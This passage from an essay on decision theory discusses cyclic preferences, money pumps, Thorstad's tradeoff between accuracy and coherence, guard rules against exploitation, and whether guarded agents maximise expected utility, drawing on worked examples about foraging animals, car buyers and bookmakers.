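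Arkes and colleagues also describe a case, from a 2007 analysis by the biologist Alasdair Houston and others, in which the best choices form a cycle. An animal in winter can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period and dies if it runs out. It chooses between two feeding patches at a time.

| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units of energy | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
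| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

With reserves between 15 and 38 units, the animal survives best if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. The last choice makes sense if the same two patches will still be there tomorrow. An animal that can fall back on C when it gets hungry can stay in A, the safe patch, for now, but one whose only fallback is B has to build up its reserves earlier.

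Nobody could use this cycle to make the animal worse off by its own standard. Feeding in A with C nearby is a different prospect from feeding in A with B nearby, and ranking all such prospects by the animal's chance of surviving the winter gives a consistent order. Like Maurice's choices about Rome and the mountains, the example shows that choices can look cyclic when the goal behind them isn't. But it does little to defend the coffee drinker, whose goals do form a cycle.

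### Cheap rules that produce cycles

A better reason to live with inconsistency is that it often comes from useful shortcuts. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares two ways of choosing among cars with automatic transmission. One is to buy the cheapest and consider safety only to break a tie. The other is to choose the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000 and the cheaper one otherwise.

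| Car | Price | Safety rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who follows the first rule has consistent preferences but will take a much less safe car to save a few dollars. A buyer who follows the second rule prefers A to B and B to C, because the cars in each pair are close in price and the first is safer. But this buyer also prefers C to A, because C is $1,200 cheaper.

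Thorstad argues that the second rule tends to produce better decisions, so a buyer who goes back to the first to stay consistent will tend to make worse ones. He doesn't measure the improvement, and he claims only that this trade-off between consistency and quality is common. A buyer could avoid the cycle by weighing every feature of every car, but a limited agent often can't do that much work.

A dealer could money-pump this buyer if the buyer owns C and treats top-ups and refunds like differences in price. The buyer would pay $999 to exchange C for B, pay another $999 to exchange B for A, and then trade A for C and a $1,001 refund. They would end up with their original car and $997 less.

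The no-worse rule stops this after the first exchange. When the dealer offers A, the buyer compares it with C, the car they gave up. A would cost them $1,998 more than keeping C would have, and at that difference they prefer C, so they refuse. They keep B, which is safer than C and cost them less than $1,000 extra. With this one added comparison, they can use the better shortcut without going round the cycle.

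Checking everything for consistency would take far longer than checking only what a dealer actually offers, which is all the car buyer has to do. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each. Comparing those 3,000 beliefs two at a time takes 4,498,500 comparisons. At one a second, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, though they put it at more than six years of such days. Even then, some inconsistencies could be missed, because three beliefs can conflict when no two of them do.

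### Deciding how to decide

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) tries to resolve this paradox by judging a choice separately from the method that led to it.

One of Thorstad's examples is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This may be the best way to choose because it saves time. But the traveller may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Thorstad thinks it was rational to use this method even though the resulting booking was irrational.

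The same distinction would apply to the film viewer who refuses *Twelve Monkeys*. They may be following the best rule available to them and still be choosing irrationally at that moment. Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences would then count against the refusal, but not against adopting the rule.

Thorstad also gives a reason not to expect a perfect guard. Trusting a quick judgment risks missing an error, but checking it may waste effort if the judgment was fine. An agent can catch every error only by checking every judgment, so one that occasionally loses a few cents to an exploiter may have the right balance between missed errors and wasted effort.

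Choosing between guarding and replacement also takes thought, as does deciding how much thought to give that choice, which seems to lead to an endless series of decisions. Thorstad replies that each decision is a separate problem, and that at some level it is best not to deliberate because the effort would outweigh the benefit. This helps to show that a rational answer exists, but the agent still has to find it. Armstrong's test has the advantage of taking very little thought.

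### Whether a guarded agent maximises expected utility

The philosopher Adam Bales argues that a system can avoid exploitation without acting like an expected-utility maximiser, according to Riley Harris's summary of Bales's paper. Some writers on AI have claimed the opposite. If guarded agents did make the same choices as expected-utility maximisers, the dispute would be only about which method takes less effort.

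The claim is right about some agents. An agent that always checks market prices, and trades only when it profits at those prices, behaves as if it wanted money, whatever its tastes. Armstrong's aggregation argument applies to an agent that takes so many small, independent gambles that luck almost cancels out. The two conditions that Cubitt and Sugden added to their definition of a safe agent also restore most of the standard theory.

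An observer who watches a guarded agent only once could also mistake it for a maximiser. When the film viewer follows the no-worse rule, the film they stop at always seems to be their favourite. But that film depends on the one they started with, so no single set of utilities for the films explains all their choices.

Assigning utilities to entire histories of trading, so that *Akira* has one value after *Life in the Undergrowth* and another after *Twelve Monkeys*, would rescue the claim, but only because any behaviour fits some set of such utilities. The claim would then be true of every agent, including one that pays to go round a cycle forever, and would not help predict what a guarded agent will do.

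An agent can also depart from expected utility without needing a guard at all. Suppose it would pay one cent to avoid a 10% chance of a disaster, and would pay the same to avoid a 1% chance, a 0.1% chance, and so on without end. Let u be the value of the cent to the agent and D the harm the disaster would do. An expected-utility maximiser would make all these payments only if

p × D > u

for every probability p, however small, and no finite D is large enough. The agent therefore violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Yet it never suffers a sure loss this way, because each cent removes a real risk.

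### A contradiction without a loss

In a passage that Levy quotes from *Why Conditionalize*, a 1972 course handout, Lewis says that holding contradictory opinions about one transaction "may or may not be risky, but it is in any case irrational". By that standard, a person with contradictory opinions who avoids crooked bookmakers is still irrational, even though they have dealt with the risk.

Arkes and colleagues judge rationality by results, such as health, wealth and accuracy. Someone who puts a 99% probability on HIV not causing AIDS, and 1% on its causing it, is coherent. But Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar belief within the South African government led to some 330,000 deaths by keeping people from getting treatment in time. Someone who puts 99.9% on HIV causing AIDS and 1% on its not causing it has better beliefs, even though they are incoherent because the probabilities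 add up to 100.9%. A bookmaker could sell that person two tickets, one paying $1 if HIV causes AIDS and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, for $1.009 in total, and the person would lose nine-tenths of a cent.

The example shows that coherence isn't enough, but Lewis claimed only that incoherence is always a fault. The second person could correct their incoherence by changing 1% to 0.1%, and would lose nothing by doing so.

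People who care only about actual losses still have some reason to look for inconsistencies in their preferences, because these can cost them money even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose a cyclist values a bicycle at $300 when they need transport and at $200 when they want to clear the garage, although nothing about the bicycle or their needs has really changed. They might buy it from one honest person for $280 and sell it to another for $220. Refusing to deal with exploiters wouldn't prevent this $60 loss. But if the cyclist never sells anything, the inconsistency costs nothing, and someone who counts only losses has no reason to resolve it.

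It is less clear that cyclic preferences contain the kind of contradiction Lewis described. The cyclist puts two values on one thing, but the coffee drinker makes three comparisons among three cups. The nearest equivalent is the contract with three clauses, which the drinker would approve clause by clause but reject as a whole. This is a contradiction if the value of a contract has to match the value of its clauses taken one at a time. Levy argues that neither form of the money pump shows cyclic preferences to be defective, and could reply that seeing all the options together may reasonably change how someone regards each one.

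Lewis also allowed for protective rules. Just before the passage about bookmakers, he wrote that people who fall short of ideal rationality would be unwise to imitate someone who is ideally rational, because some of their departures from the ideal make up for others. He was writing about beliefs, but the viewer's refusal of *Twelve Monkeys* works in the same way. It goes against one preference but makes up for the cycle in their preferences. A viewer who means to replace their preferences should therefore keep the rule until they have repaired the cycle, because otherwise an exploiter could start the pump again.
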